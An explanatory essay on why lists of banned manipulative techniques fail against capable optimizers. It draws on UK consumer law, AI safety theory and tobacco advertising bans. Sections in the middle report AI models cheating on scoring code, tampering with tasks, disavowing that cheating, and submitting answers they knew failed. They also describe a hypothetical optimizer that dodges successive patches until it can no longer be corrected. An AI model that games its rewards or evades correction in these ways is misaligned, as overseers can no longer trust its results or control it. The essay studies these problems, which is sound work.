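# Why enumerated bans on manipulative techniques fail against capable persuaders

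## What is an enumerated ban, and what other kinds of rule are there?

An enumerated ban forbids specific named techniques and nothing else. Lawyers often call it a blacklist. In British consumer law, a schedule to the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lists 32 things that a trader may never do to a consumer, and official guidance on the Act, *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), illustrates almost all of them with examples. A shop may not put up a "closing down sale" sign when it is staying open. A doorstep seller may not tell a householder that the seller's job depends on the purchase. European Union law has a similar blacklist, advertising codes contain others, and AI companies write them for their models and users.

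A trader can read such a list before acting, and a regulator can compare it with what the trader did. But a seller who loses one trick still wants the sale, and may find another that the list does not mention. Regulatory history, machine learning and experiments on people provide evidence on whether this happens often enough to make lists a poor defence, especially against firms and programs that are very good at searching for new tricks.

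### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. Deception is manipulation that works by deliberately causing false beliefs. These working definitions follow *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how far a language model (a program trained on text to produce text) can manipulate people. An undertaker who explains the difference between two coffins is using persuasion. Hinting that the cheaper coffin would shame the family is manipulation, even if every word is true, and falsely claiming that it has sold out is deception.

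Philosophers dispute the middle definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It finds cases that each family handles badly. Nagging, for instance, is hard to explain as trickery because it hides nothing. A book chapter, *An Elusive Concept* (2025), raises the suspicion that no definition will capture the idea. The dispute helps to explain why lists are so common, since legislators can agree to ban fake countdown clocks without agreeing on what manipulation is.

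Rule-makers who do want a definition can define manipulation by its method or its outcome. A method-based definition depends on how the influence works, for example through false urgency or appeals to guilt. An outcome-based definition depends on what the influence does to the person's beliefs, choices or interests. Akbulut and colleagues make a corresponding distinction between two kinds of harm: manipulation wrongs people by the way it treats their judgment, even when it fails, and it may also leave them worse off when it succeeds. An enumerated ban is a method-based definition that lists individual techniques without a general principle connecting them.

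### Four forms of rule

Under a **list of banned techniques**, the enforcer must prove that the trader did the listed thing, but not that it affected consumers. British law presumes that its 32 listed practices are unfair in all circumstances. This makes a listed ban quick to apply, though an item can have its own conditions. Under the item on countdown clocks, for example, the enforcer must show that the trader falsely claimed a product, or a particular deal on it, was available only for a limited period, and did so to get an instant decision and leave shoppers too little time or opportunity to make an informed choice.

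A **general clause** is a broad standard, such as a ban on "unfair" practices, that courts and regulators apply case by case. The British one requires "professional diligence", the skill and care a consumer would expect given honest practice or good faith. *Unfair commercial practices* describes it as a safety net for conduct, including new practices, that the more specific rules don't cover. The standards against misleading and aggressive practices are narrower than the general clause but broader than the list, and they work in much the same way as the general clause. The enforcer has to prove that the trader fell below the standard and that this would probably lead the average consumer to a different decision.

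The enforcer can meet that second step without producing a real shopper whom the practice swayed, because the average consumer is an imaginary person who is reasonably well informed and reasonably careful. Mr Justice Richards (2026) explained how the test works under the similar rules that preceded the 2024 Act in *Competition and Markets Authority v Emma Matratzen GmbH & Ors*. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the United Kingdom, had sued the online mattress seller Emma. The court could judge without expert evidence whether the average consumer would have decided differently without the misleading act. Even a click on a product description counts as a decision.

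An **outcome test** prohibits influence based on its effect on the person, and a pure version would not mention methods. The enforcer would have to measure an effect, then show that the seller's influence caused it and that it was bad enough to count. Legislators usually combine different kinds of rule. The European Union's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues summarise it, prohibits "subliminal techniques" and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

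Much then depends on which outcome the rule-maker picks. Emma argued that its misleading discounts had done no collective harm, because nobody had shown that its customers regretted buying, and about three quarters of 32,830 customers had rated their mattresses at least eight out of ten. Richards rejected the argument because the legal test is whether a misleading practice altered decisions, and buyers' satisfaction doesn't show whether it did. Emma would have had a much stronger defence under a rule based on regret or financial loss.

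The last form is a **list of what is permitted**, with everything else forbidden. For example, a rule might allow an online shop to display only a price, a description and a delivery date. The enforcer then only has to prove that the shop displayed something else. A seller who invents a new technique must get it added to the list before using it, so novelty no longer helps the seller.

This kind of rule also forbids harmless practices that nobody thought to permit. In the Emma case, the CMA asked for an order with a similar structure, confined to one kind of claim. Subject to some exceptions, Emma could advertise a reduction from a higher price only if it sold one mattress at the higher price for every two at the lower. Richards refused, and gave an example of what the ratio would wrongly forbid. A shop honestly prices a mattress at £1,000 and sells none because, without its knowledge, a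 rival is charging £800 for something comparable. The shop then cuts its price to £750. Buyers on the first day could reasonably think they had got a good deal, yet the shop would break the order by advertising the reduction.

### One countdown timer under four rules

For example, a shop might sell a mattress at half price beside a clock counting down to midnight, then restart the clock at midnight and keep the same price. The British list bans this false timer regardless of how shoppers react.

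Now suppose the shop changes its routine to comply with the ban. The Spring Sale really does end at midnight, as its clock shows. The next morning Bedroom Week begins, with the same mattress at half price and a new clock, and another sale follows that. Every sale and deadline is real, but a shopper who hurries to beat the clock still gains nothing.

Read literally, the list misses this second practice if the shop claims only that the sale is ending, which is true. The official reading is wider. *Unfair commercial practices* treats a truthful deadline as unlikely to cause trouble unless a substantially similar offer appears soon afterwards. One of its examples is a game that sells a costume as available for five days only and offers it again ten days later. The exact wording matters because "only available at this price until midnight" becomes false when the price returns, whereas "Spring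 Sale ends at midnight" does not. It is unsettled how far the wider reading will extend. The law firm TLT's *CMA secures High Court Order against Emma Sleep over misleading sales promotions* (2026) notes that the CMA must still prove falsity and purpose, and that its approach in the live investigations of Wayfair and Appliances Direct remains to be seen.

Parliament has already widened this item once. The older British list, *Commercial practices which are in all circumstances considered unfair*, covered only claims that an offer would last for a "very limited time", which lawyers generally took to mean explicit hurry-up messages, according to TLT. The 2024 Act deleted the word "very".

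The broad standard against misleading practices covers the renewed sales much more directly. The CMA's *Urgency claims and price reduction claims* gives almost the same example, in which a trader offers 50% off one product from 1 to 7 May, then 50% off everything, including that product, from 8 to 14 May. The CMA regards the first deadline as misleading even though it is literally true, because the shopper had no real need to rush.

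Emma did something close to this. Every day from 13 January 2022 to 2 March 2024, except in November 2022, it ran a site-wide or category-wide discount claim while presenting the offers as limited in time. When a timer reached zero, the same promotion or a very similar one came back. In May 2026, three and a half years after the investigation opened, the company admitted that it had broken the law with misleading timers and agreed to stop (CMA, 2026). The case took that long partly because the CMA's older powers did not let it impose fines without going to court, but a broad standard also gives the two sides more to argue about.

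The settlement then turned part of the standard back into specific rules. According to *Wakeup call for Emma Sleep*, a note by the law firm Bristows, Emma may not start a new timer on a substantially similar promotion within 28 days of the old one ending. A seller bound only by that rule could wait out the 28 days. But Emma also promised not to give consumers a false impression that they must act quickly, and that broader promise still applies after the 28 days.

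An outcome test gives a less certain answer, because it depends on which outcome counts. If the test is whether a decision changed, the renewed sales fail once someone shows that the clocks made people buy sooner or compare fewer mattresses. If the test is financial loss, the sales may well pass, because the hurried buyer paid the same price that next week's buyer will pay and lost only the chance to shop around, which is hard to value in money.

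A permitted list that leaves out countdown clocks stops both practices, but it also stops an honest shop from putting a clock on its one sale of the year. If the drafters permit "sales with a stated end date", the endless series of short sales is lawful again. Permitted lists can therefore have loopholes too, when their drafters describe an item too loosely.

### Optimizers and capable persuaders

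An optimizer is any person, firm or program that searches for the option that scores best on a goal. It can arrive at the renewed sales without the shop's owner planning them or anyone intending to mislead.

Firms do this routinely by A/B testing. The shop shows page A to a random half of its visitors and page B to the other half, counts the purchases without recording the reasons for them, and keeps the page that sells more. If 300 of 10,000 visitors buy from the plain page and 360 of 10,000 buy from the page with the false timer, the shop keeps the timer. If a ban then removes the timer, the shop tests the remaining pages, and if the page with the renewed sales does best, with 350 buyers, the shop keeps that one.

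Emma's internal emails show a firm searching in this way. In March 2022 the Advertising Standards Authority, which regulates British advertising, ruled against two of its discount claims. A member of the UK team told colleagues that they were "testing different alternatives" that would continue the high-discount strategy "in a more indirect way", including bundles, private sales and newly listed products. The CMA saw this as a plan to mislead, but Richards declined to infer one because the documents could also fairly be read as an effort to advertise discounts as hard as the law allowed. The motive makes little difference to a ban, because in either case the firm is looking for practices the rules don't cover.

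Reinforcement learning gives a computer program the same habit. The program tries something and receives a number, called the reward. A training procedure then adjusts the program so that whatever earned a high reward becomes more likely. With a language model, the attempts are pieces of text. Suppose a charity trains a model to raise money and sets the reward equal to the sum each reader gives. The model produces thousands of appeals, and training makes it more likely to write appeals like the ones that brought in money, without anyone having to work out why they worked. An appeal that works through guilt and an appeal that works through good evidence earn the same reward if each brings in £20. Strictly speaking, the training procedure does the searching and the model retains what the search found, though a model that drafts several messages and picks the most promising one is also searching.

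A capable persuader is one that can find and use many different ways of changing what people believe or do. A market trader may have a handful of pitches, while a language model can produce a new one for every customer. Feedback matters as much as this breadth, because a persuader cannot improve its messages without learning which ones worked. Tailoring the message to the person may add more, but the evidence is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues report that Matz and colleagues (2024) found messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile significantly more persuasive, while Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found only small gains from personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI models out-persuaded humans who had a financial incentive to succeed.

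### The thesis, and what would count against it

The thesis is that an enumerated ban fails against a capable persuader because the persuader substitutes an unlisted technique that serves the same goal, and people end up about as manipulated as before.

The last part of that sentence is hard to establish. A shop that replaces its false timer with a longer guarantee has also substituted one technique for another, but in that case the ban has done what its drafters hoped. Counting the new techniques that appear after a ban therefore proves little. Supporting the thesis requires evidence that the replacements get around people's judgment as the old technique did, and that they work about as well.

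The claim that enumerated bans fail against capable persuaders would be weakened if a regulator banned a technique and the lost sales did not return by other means, or returned only through substitutes that cost more and persuaded fewer people. It would be weakened further if language models trained to avoid a dozen listed behaviours also avoided related behaviours that were not listed, since the training would then have generalized beyond the list. Experiments on people could also undermine the claim. If a persuader denied every manipulative technique keeps most of its power by giving people accurate and relevant facts, then few rule-makers meant to forbid the influence that survives the ban.

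Lists seldom stand alone, which complicates this evidence. Where a general clause also applies, as in Britain, a practice the list doesn't cover may still be unlawful. How well a list works may also depend on the persuader. It could work well enough against a trader with four pitches and fail against a program with four thousand, so results from one cannot simply be applied to the other.

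## Why would an optimizer find a way around a list?

If a shop runs A/B tests, the effect of banning one of its pages depends on how well the best remaining page sells and how closely it resembles the banned one. AI researchers have studied the general problem because the programs they train often get around prohibitions in the same way.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The problem is usually called "nearest unblocked strategy", a name that comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. The fullest statement of the argument is the entry *Nearest unblocked strategy* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety. A program ranks its options by how well they serve a goal, and option X comes first. The programmers dislike X, so they subtract points from anything that fits their description of it. The program then takes whichever option now scores highest. X scored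 well because of certain features, and an option that shares most of them will probably score well too. The new winner may therefore be X, changed just enough to fall outside the description.

Yudkowsky's example is a program whose goal is human happiness. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. The programmers are pleased and give it more computing power. It can now consider more options, and it plans to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from any outcome in which the program administers heroin. The program, now slightly more intelligent, switches to cocaine. The programmers go through the official schedule of prohibited drugs and penalize each one, and the program plans research on a new drug that no schedule mentions.

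The programmers then penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and the program plans to build a separate machine to do it. They extend the penalty to machines, and it plans to pay humans to do it. They extend it again, and it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After they penalize that too, the program goes back to the landladies' rubbish and all seems well. Later it becomes able to alter people's brains to produce their own opiates, and by then it is too capable for the programmers to edit.

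After each fix in this story, the program behaves well for a while because it hasn't yet found anything better than the innocent options. A regulator who checked during that time would conclude that the ban had worked. The fixes also become broader, and by the end the programmers are forbidding whole categories, so the story is a warning about loosely drawn general rules as well as about lists.

The story is invented, and Yudkowsky attaches three conditions to it. The program must be searching for whatever serves its goal. The options must be too varied for anyone to describe every close variant of a banned one. In noughts and crosses, a ban on playing in the centre works because anyone can check all nine squares and see that no other square serves the same purpose. The programmers must also lack an exact definition of what they value. Nobody can check every move in chess, but checkmate has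 an exact definition, so a chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches to tell good play from bad.

Online selling meets all three conditions. The shop is searching for ways to maximize sales, there are countless ways to hurry a shopper, and sales don't measure what the rule-maker wants to protect. Arbital adds that people often respond to a new law by moving to a similar practice that barely complies, though it gives no figures on how often.

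Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that a system built to maximize a goal minus some improvised penalties "looks totally doomed", and doubted that sensible people would build one. This is a good answer for an AI developer, who can choose a different design, but it doesn't help a consumer regulator, because firms that maximize sales already exist and the regulator can only add penalties. Yudkowsky himself preferred a list of approved strategies. That would also forbid a good deal of harmless selling, as the example of the honest shop with its one sale of the year showed.

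Real AI systems also behave this way. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour from researchers, including cases where a system satisfied the letter of its task but not its purpose. They report that today's large general-purpose models have not removed the problem and can make it worse. Researchers picked these anecdotes for being surprising, so the collection cannot show how common the behaviour is. The argument also doesn't imply that every fix must fail. Arbital's *Patch resistance*, a companion entry on problems that reappear elsewhere after a simple repair, uses the label to warn against naive solutions, not to claim that a problem has no solution.

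### When is an imperfect goal safe to pursue?

The rule-maker wants sales without manipulation, but the seller pursues a stand-in for that goal, sales without fines. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to pursue such a stand-in, which they call a proxy. A proxy is hackable if it ranks one policy, or way of behaving, above another that the true goal ranks higher. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a search that improves the proxy score can never make things worse by the true goal.

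They illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, for an owner who values each clean room equally. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the robot may skip the kitchen, but it can never earn more reward by switching to a combination the owner likes less, so the proxy is unhackable. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, even though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

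An incomplete instruction can be safe if everything it omits, taken together, matters no more than any single thing it mentions. For a blacklist, this would roughly mean that all the unlisted tricks combined do no more harm than the mildest listed one, which few drafters could guarantee.

Even this limited safety disappears when the optimizer can mix its behaviour freely. Suppose the proxy and the true goal agree on which of a shop's pages is best and which is worst, and a third page lies somewhere between. The shop can also toss a weighted coin for each visitor, showing the best page on heads and the worst on tails. The third page may be exactly as good as a coin that lands heads 60% of the time by the proxy, but only as good as a 40% coin by the true goal. A fair coin is then worse than the third page by the proxy but better by the true goal, so the proxy is hackable. This can be ruled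 out for every page only if the proxy and the true goal rank everything identically, or if the proxy gives every page the same score and so gives no guidance.

Skalse and colleagues extended this result to any set of policies that contains an "open set", which roughly means that the optimizer can adjust all its probabilities a little in any direction. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible does not help, since those also contain an open set. But if the number of policies is finite and at least two of them lead to different outcomes, there is always a useful, unhackable proxy that is simpler than the true goal or differs from it in some other way. A market trader with a handful of fixed pitches fits that case. The theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, however, and not that a regulator's list is one.

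These results set a very high standard. One badly ranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no search would ever find it. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, under which hacking occurs only when optimizing the proxy produces worse results, by the true goal, than a baseline such as the way people typically drive. If the baseline is ordinary shopkeeping, a blacklist with gaps could pass this test as long as optimized selling under the list left shoppers no worse off. The theorem therefore supports the claim that no simple list is provably safe against a flexible persuader, but it doesn't show how much harm would get through.

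### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the harm that can result when a program pursues a goal that mentions only some of the attributes of the world a person cares about. The attributes compete for limited resources. In the paper's example, the designers of a system that recommends online content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four scores. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the scores cannot add up to more than 100.

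The designers might include only revenue and engagement in the goal, because diversity and well-being are hard to measure. In a made-up example, revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the program shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, all four attributes reach 5 and the total rises to 20, so the incomplete goal appears to be working. But the program keeps going until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero, which brings the total down to about 14.

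Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, pursuing any incomplete goal eventually drives total utility below any given level, however many attributes the goal includes and whatever search method the program uses. Roughly, the conditions are that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall a long way.

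A ban on false timers gives the seller one more constraint, but the seller's goal may still leave out the shopper's time, composure and chance to compare prices. The potential harm varies widely. A shopper who feels harassed by a website can close it, which limits the damage, but a chatbot that a lonely person talks to every evening may be able to push much further.

Human agreements normally have omissions of this kind too. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers with people who draft contracts, because both have to turn what they want into terms that guide someone else's behaviour, and both lose something in doing so. People who write contracts usually deal with this by renegotiating, rather than by trying to make the list of terms complete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that a version of this works in their model. If a human rewrites the goal at regular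 intervals, always including the attributes that matter most at that point, each round can bring a real improvement.

The guarantee has two further conditions. The program must not destroy anything wastefully, so that whatever the omitted attributes lose, the included ones gain. It must also change the world slowly enough for people to react. Online selling often fails to meet the second condition, because a shop can finish an A/B test in days, while the CMA's case against Emma took three and a half years.

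### How much does a ban take away?

A toy model, made up for illustration, can give a rough estimate of the loss. A persuader has n techniques, each with a strength that could represent the extra sales it brings in. The strengths are random and independent. The drafters know which five techniques are strongest and ban exactly those, so the persuader uses the sixth strongest.

In one version, the strengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that each extra unit of strength makes a technique about 2.7 times rarer. The average gap between the best technique and the second best is then 1. The average gap between the second and the third is 1/2, the next is 1/3, and so on, down to the weakest technique, which stands 1/n above zero on average. Adding up all the gaps gives the expected strength of the best technique:

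H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

H(n) is the nth harmonic number. Banning the top five techniques removes the first five gaps, which add up to H(5), or about 2.28, so the best remaining technique has an expected strength of H(n) − H(5). The reduction is always 2.28, which is a large share of the original strength for a persuader with few techniques and a small share for one with many.

In the other version, the strengths follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 2. At any level, techniques twice as strong are four times rarer, so a few techniques are much stronger than the rest. On average, the second-best technique has half the strength of the best, the third has 3/4 of the strength of the second, and the next three fractions are 5/6, 7/8 and 9/10. Multiplying all five gives about 0.25. The fractions don't depend on the number of techniques, so the persuader keeps about a quarter of its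 original best strength whether it has 20 techniques or a million.

| Techniques | Exponential: best before and after the ban | Share kept | Pareto: best before and after the ban | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.6 and 1.3 | 37% | 8.0 and 2.0 | 25% |
| 2,000 | 8.2 and 5.9 | 72% | 79 and 20 | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 and 12.1 | 84% | 1,772 and 436 | 25% |

(The shares come from unrounded strengths.)

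Lists therefore fail when many techniques are nearly as good as the best, and work when a few are much stronger than the rest. But even in the Pareto version, a list that works may leave a persuader with a lot of power. Five bans remove three quarters of the power of a persuader with 2,000 techniques, but its best remaining technique has a strength of about 20, more than twice the strength of anything available to a persuader with 20 techniques and no bans. The public still faces more pressure from the stronger persuader than it did from the weaker one.

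In the exponential version, lengthening the list helps less and less. The first five bans remove 2.28, and the next five remove about 0.65. If the list had 32 items, like the British one, a persuader that started with 2,000 techniques would keep about half of its original best, and one that started with a million would keep about 72%.

The mathematics doesn't settle which version is closer to real persuasion, and experiments on AI systems have given results of both kinds. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), closing known loopholes in a test environment cut the rate of cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% without measurably reducing success at the tasks. But in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) patched each loophole a model found in simulated regulations, and the model was still finding new ones after 100 rounds.

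### What the model leaves out

The toy model treats techniques as unrelated, but many have near-copies. In the invented A/B test of the false timer, the renewed sales kept 50 of the 60 extra buyers. Near-copies weaken a list most when one technique dominates, which is when a list ought to work. If the dominant technique has a lawful near-copy with 90% of its strength, a persuader who switches after a ban loses only 10% of that strength. Drafters can respond by writing each item broadly enough to cover a group of similar techniques, as Parliament did when it deleted "very" from the item on time limits.

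A persuader can also combine elements nobody would think to ban. Twenty permitted page elements make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 sets of three. A real deadline, a true count of the mattresses left and a one-click checkout may each be harmless but together rush people into buying. Liu and colleagues raise the same concern about AI agents, whose plans may become harmful only when they combine several permissible actions.

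Misleading selections of true facts are even harder to list. Suppose a seller knows ten facts about a mattress, three favourable and seven unfavourable, and has room to mention three. There are 120 ways to choose, and exactly one leaves out every drawback. A rule against false statements doesn't prohibit that selection, because each statement is true. A drafter couldn't name it in advance either, because the same three facts would fairly describe a mattress with no drawbacks.

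The resources needed to test techniques help the regulator by limiting how many a persuader tries. In the exponential version, testing one more technique after n others raises the expected strength of the best one by only 1/(n + 1). If each test uses resources worth 0.05 units of strength, a persuader that decides in advance how many to test should stop at about 20. If each test uses only 0.0005 units' worth, it should stop at about 2,000. The number of techniques in the table therefore depends partly on the resources each test takes, and a list can no longer restrain the persuader once tests take few enough.

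A language model can write new messages with very little effort, but learning which ones work can still take many visitors. At 10,000 visitors per page, as in the A/B example, comparing 2,000 pages takes 20 million visitors. Few shops have that many, though a large platform does, and a persuader that could predict people's reactions accurately would need far fewer. Targeting the search itself has some theoretical support. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under a mild condition, even a goal containing very little information about what people want can do some good if the agent pursues it weakly enough.

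The model also assumes a fixed list, whereas real regulators update theirs. The effect of updating depends on how quickly the regulator bans techniques compared with how quickly the persuader replaces them. If a firm needs a week to find a replacement and the regulator needs three and a half years to ban it, the firm has a working technique more than 99% of the time. If the regulator also needs only a week, the firm has one half the time. A slow regulator may still do some good, because each new ban forces the firm to search again and the next technique may be weaker.

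### Can a system learn what a ban is for?

All of this assumes that the optimizer takes each ban to cover only what it names. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested that it could instead treat the bans as examples and work out what they have in common. He imagined a cleaning robot that rushes its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they go on to forbid breaking blue, red and mauve vases. If the robot had learned "don't break vases" from the first few bans, it would spare a green vase without needing another rule.

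This is more plausible than it may sound, because even the first rule requires the robot to generalize enough to recognize a white vase in any room and any light. "Don't break vases" is also simpler than "don't break white, blue or red vases", so a learning method that favours simple patterns will tend to find the broader rule. Armstrong hoped that enough examples might teach a system restrictions quite unlike any of them, but left open whether a system could learn these without also learning to manipulate the people who set the rules.

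Manipulation is a less clearly defined category than vases. Suppose a system learns from bans on false timers, false closing-down sales and false claims that stock is running out. It could learn "don't lie about availability", which permits the renewed sales, or "don't hurry shoppers without a good reason", which rules them out. Both rules fit all three bans, and the narrower one is at least as simple. To teach the broader one, the drafters would have to include examples of misleading pressure that contains no lie, so Armstrong's method depends heavily on which examples are on the list.

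Marklund and colleagues argue more generally that there are too many possible failures to list in advance, even though designers can usually rule out any particular one once they have seen it. In their model, the designer of a very capable agent must identify many safe outcomes, because any one of them may turn out to be unattainable. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer needs roughly a million.

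Their first theorem assumes that learning about one outcome tells the agent nothing about any other, which rules out Armstrong's idea by assumption. A second theorem lets the agent generalize perfectly within a group of similar outcomes. They argue that this helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, so the agent needs about as many safe groups as it previously needed safe outcomes. But the second theorem still assumes that nothing learned about one group applies to another, so it doesn't refute Armstrong's hope that some lessons would.

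Even a system that has learned the right category may not act on it. It may understand the purpose of a ban well enough to tell which unlisted practices would defeat that purpose, but lack the motivation to avoid them when they would help it reach its goal. People can easily have this understanding without the motivation. A lawyer who understands why a rule exists is well placed to find the gap in it, and Emma's UK team evidently knew what the regulator had objected to when the team tested alternatives.

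AI systems can also recognize what users want and still act against it. METR, which tests advanced models, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how models from several developers got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the task. The models cheated even though they could recognize that users did not want this, and they disavowed such cheating when METR asked about it. In a later training experiment, described in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026), a model increasingly acknowledged in its written reasoning that an answer failed the task, but submitted it anyway.

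METR also varied the wording of its instructions, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports the results. The rate of cheating was 80% under the original instructions, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 70% with "Please do not reward hack". It was 95% when the instructions asked for only methods that the task's designer probably intended, which was the wording closest to stating the purpose of the rule. Differences of this size may mean little, but none of the wordings came near to stopping the behaviour. MIRI also reports many cases from 2026 that look deliberate and premeditated, so the behaviour was not confined to 2025.

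Training can change what a model tends to do, which makes it a stronger tool than an instruction in a prompt. Armstrong's proposal could therefore still succeed if penalties for a few listed techniques made a model less inclined to manipulate people at all. Researchers could test this by leaving one manipulative technique out of training, then giving the model a task where that technique would help and seeing whether the model used it. Asking the model to sort practices into acceptable and manipulative would test only whether it understood the difference.

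## What happened when advertising rules banned named techniques?

Governments have banned particular kinds of cigarette advertising since 1965, when Britain took cigarette commercials off television. In the United States, manufacturers reported how many cigarettes they sold and how much they spent on each kind of advertising, so researchers can see where the money went after a ban and whether people smoked less.

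### The American broadcast ban of 1971

Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from the start of 1971. Cigarette companies had spent 69% of their advertising money on those two media the year before. The table shows their spending in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| Medium | 1970 | 1971 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television and radio | 217.4 | 2.2 | 0 |
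| Magazines | 49.5 | 98.3 | 114.6 |
| Newspapers | 14.7 | 59.3 | 80.5 |
| Outdoor and transit | 11.7 | 60.6 | 71.4 |
| Direct and other | 21.4 | 31.2 | 40.3 |
| Total | 314.7 | 251.6 | 306.8 |

In the first year, spending outside broadcasting rose by $152 million, about 70% of the amount that broadcasting lost. By 1974 the total was almost back to its old level, though inflation meant the money bought less. Matthes, Evans-Reeves and colleagues (2026), in *The policy implementation playbook*, reviewed 308 sources on how tobacco companies respond to new rules. They report that after the American ban the companies advertised more in magazines, particularly those for women and young people. Some also brought out little cigars that resembled cigarettes but fell outside the ban.

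Cigarette sales per adult dropped by about 5% between 1967 and 1970, then rose by nearly 4% over the next three years, despite the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising. But the ban had also ended a campaign against smoking. A rule called the Fairness Doctrine had required broadcasters to carry one anti-smoking announcement for every five cigarette advertisements, and that duty lapsed when the advertisements stopped.

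Economists have tried to isolate the effect of the ban by estimating how much people would have smoked without it, given prices, incomes and other influences. *Advertising bans as a means of tobacco control policy* (Quentin, Neubauer and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 15 such studies. Five found a statistically significant fall in consumption, seven found a fall that could have been chance, two found a rise that could also have been chance, and one gave no direction. Estimates ranged from a 3–4% fall to a 4.9% rise. The effect is hard to isolate this way when one country introduced a ban once, just as the anti-smoking announcements also stopped. One of the 15 studies, by Franke (1994), found that the announcements had reduced smoking and that cigarette advertising had not increased it.

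Franke's second finding fits the industry's argument that advertising moves smokers between brands and doesn't create new ones. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) also found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after the ban, although it had stimulated competition between companies before 1971. If that is right, the ban could not have cut smoking by much even if the companies had saved all the money. The American case shows that firms can replace a major technique within about a year, but not that the replacement persuaded people as well as the original, because nobody knows how persuasive the original was.

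The money has since moved again, this time into price discounts. Discounts to retailers and wholesalers made up 86% of American cigarette marketing in 2021, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law in the United States. Total marketing spending was still $8.01 billion in 2022, according to the FTC's *2022 Cigarette Report*. A discount sells cigarettes by making them cheaper, which doesn't bypass anyone's judgment the way a false promise does. A health minister who wants less smoking would count this substitution as a failure, but it is at least partly a success for someone concerned only with manipulation.

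### Why partial bans can do little and comprehensive bans more

Each extra advertisement in a medium tends to sell less than the one before, because most of the people who would respond have already done so. Saffer (2003), in *The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption*, used these diminishing returns to explain why the breadth of a ban matters. Companies respond to a narrow ban by moving to other media and other kinds of marketing, where their spending is slightly less effective, and they may spend more to make up the difference.

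An invented example shows how quickly the effect can grow. A company can advertise in ten equally good media, and the extra sales it gets from each one equal the square root of the millions of pounds it spends there. With n media and a budget of B, spread evenly, its total gain is

n × √(B/n) = √(nB)

With ten media and £100 million, the gain is 31.6. Banning one medium reduces it to 30, a 5% loss that the company can recover by spending 11% more. Banning five reduces the gain to 22.4. With nine banned, the gain is 10, and the company would need ten times its original budget to recover the loss. Banning the last medium removes the remaining 10, about six times as much as the first ban removed.

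The best-known evidence for this pattern comes from 22 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich nations, between 1970 and 1992. Saffer and Chaloupka (1999), in *Tobacco Advertising*, estimated that a comprehensive set of bans reduced tobacco consumption by 6.3%, while a limited set had little or no effect. They controlled for tobacco prices, incomes, unemployment, lasting differences between countries and changes that affected every country in the same year.

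Saffer reached the same conclusion in a later study of 102 countries. Consumption per person fell by about 8% in countries with complete bans and by 1% in those without, according to figures from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which lobbies for stricter rules. But the 102-country study had no consistent data on prices or incomes. In the 22-country study, the estimated effect of a ban tended to shrink when the models included such factors, so the larger study may overstate the effect.

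Other economists have analysed similar data and disagreed. *Youth smoking prevalence in developed and developing countries* lists four earlier cross-country studies of adults in developed countries, of which two found that comprehensive bans had modest effects and two found none. The effects are hard to measure partly because governments rarely ban all tobacco advertising without changing anything else. Finland banned it in 1977, and one study estimated that consumption was 7% lower than it would otherwise have been, but Quentin and colleagues point out that other tobacco rules began at the same time. In a study of alcohol, Saffer and Dhaval Dave found that heavier drinking made advertising bans more likely, so a simple comparison of countries could hide some of a ban's effect.

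There is also evidence that partial bans work. Economic Research Southern Africa's *Policy Paper 13* added 30 developing countries to the analysis and found that limited bans reduced consumption there as well. Diminishing returns could explain the difference if companies in those countries had fewer media to move their advertising to, or had not yet saturated them, but the paper's result doesn't depend on that explanation.

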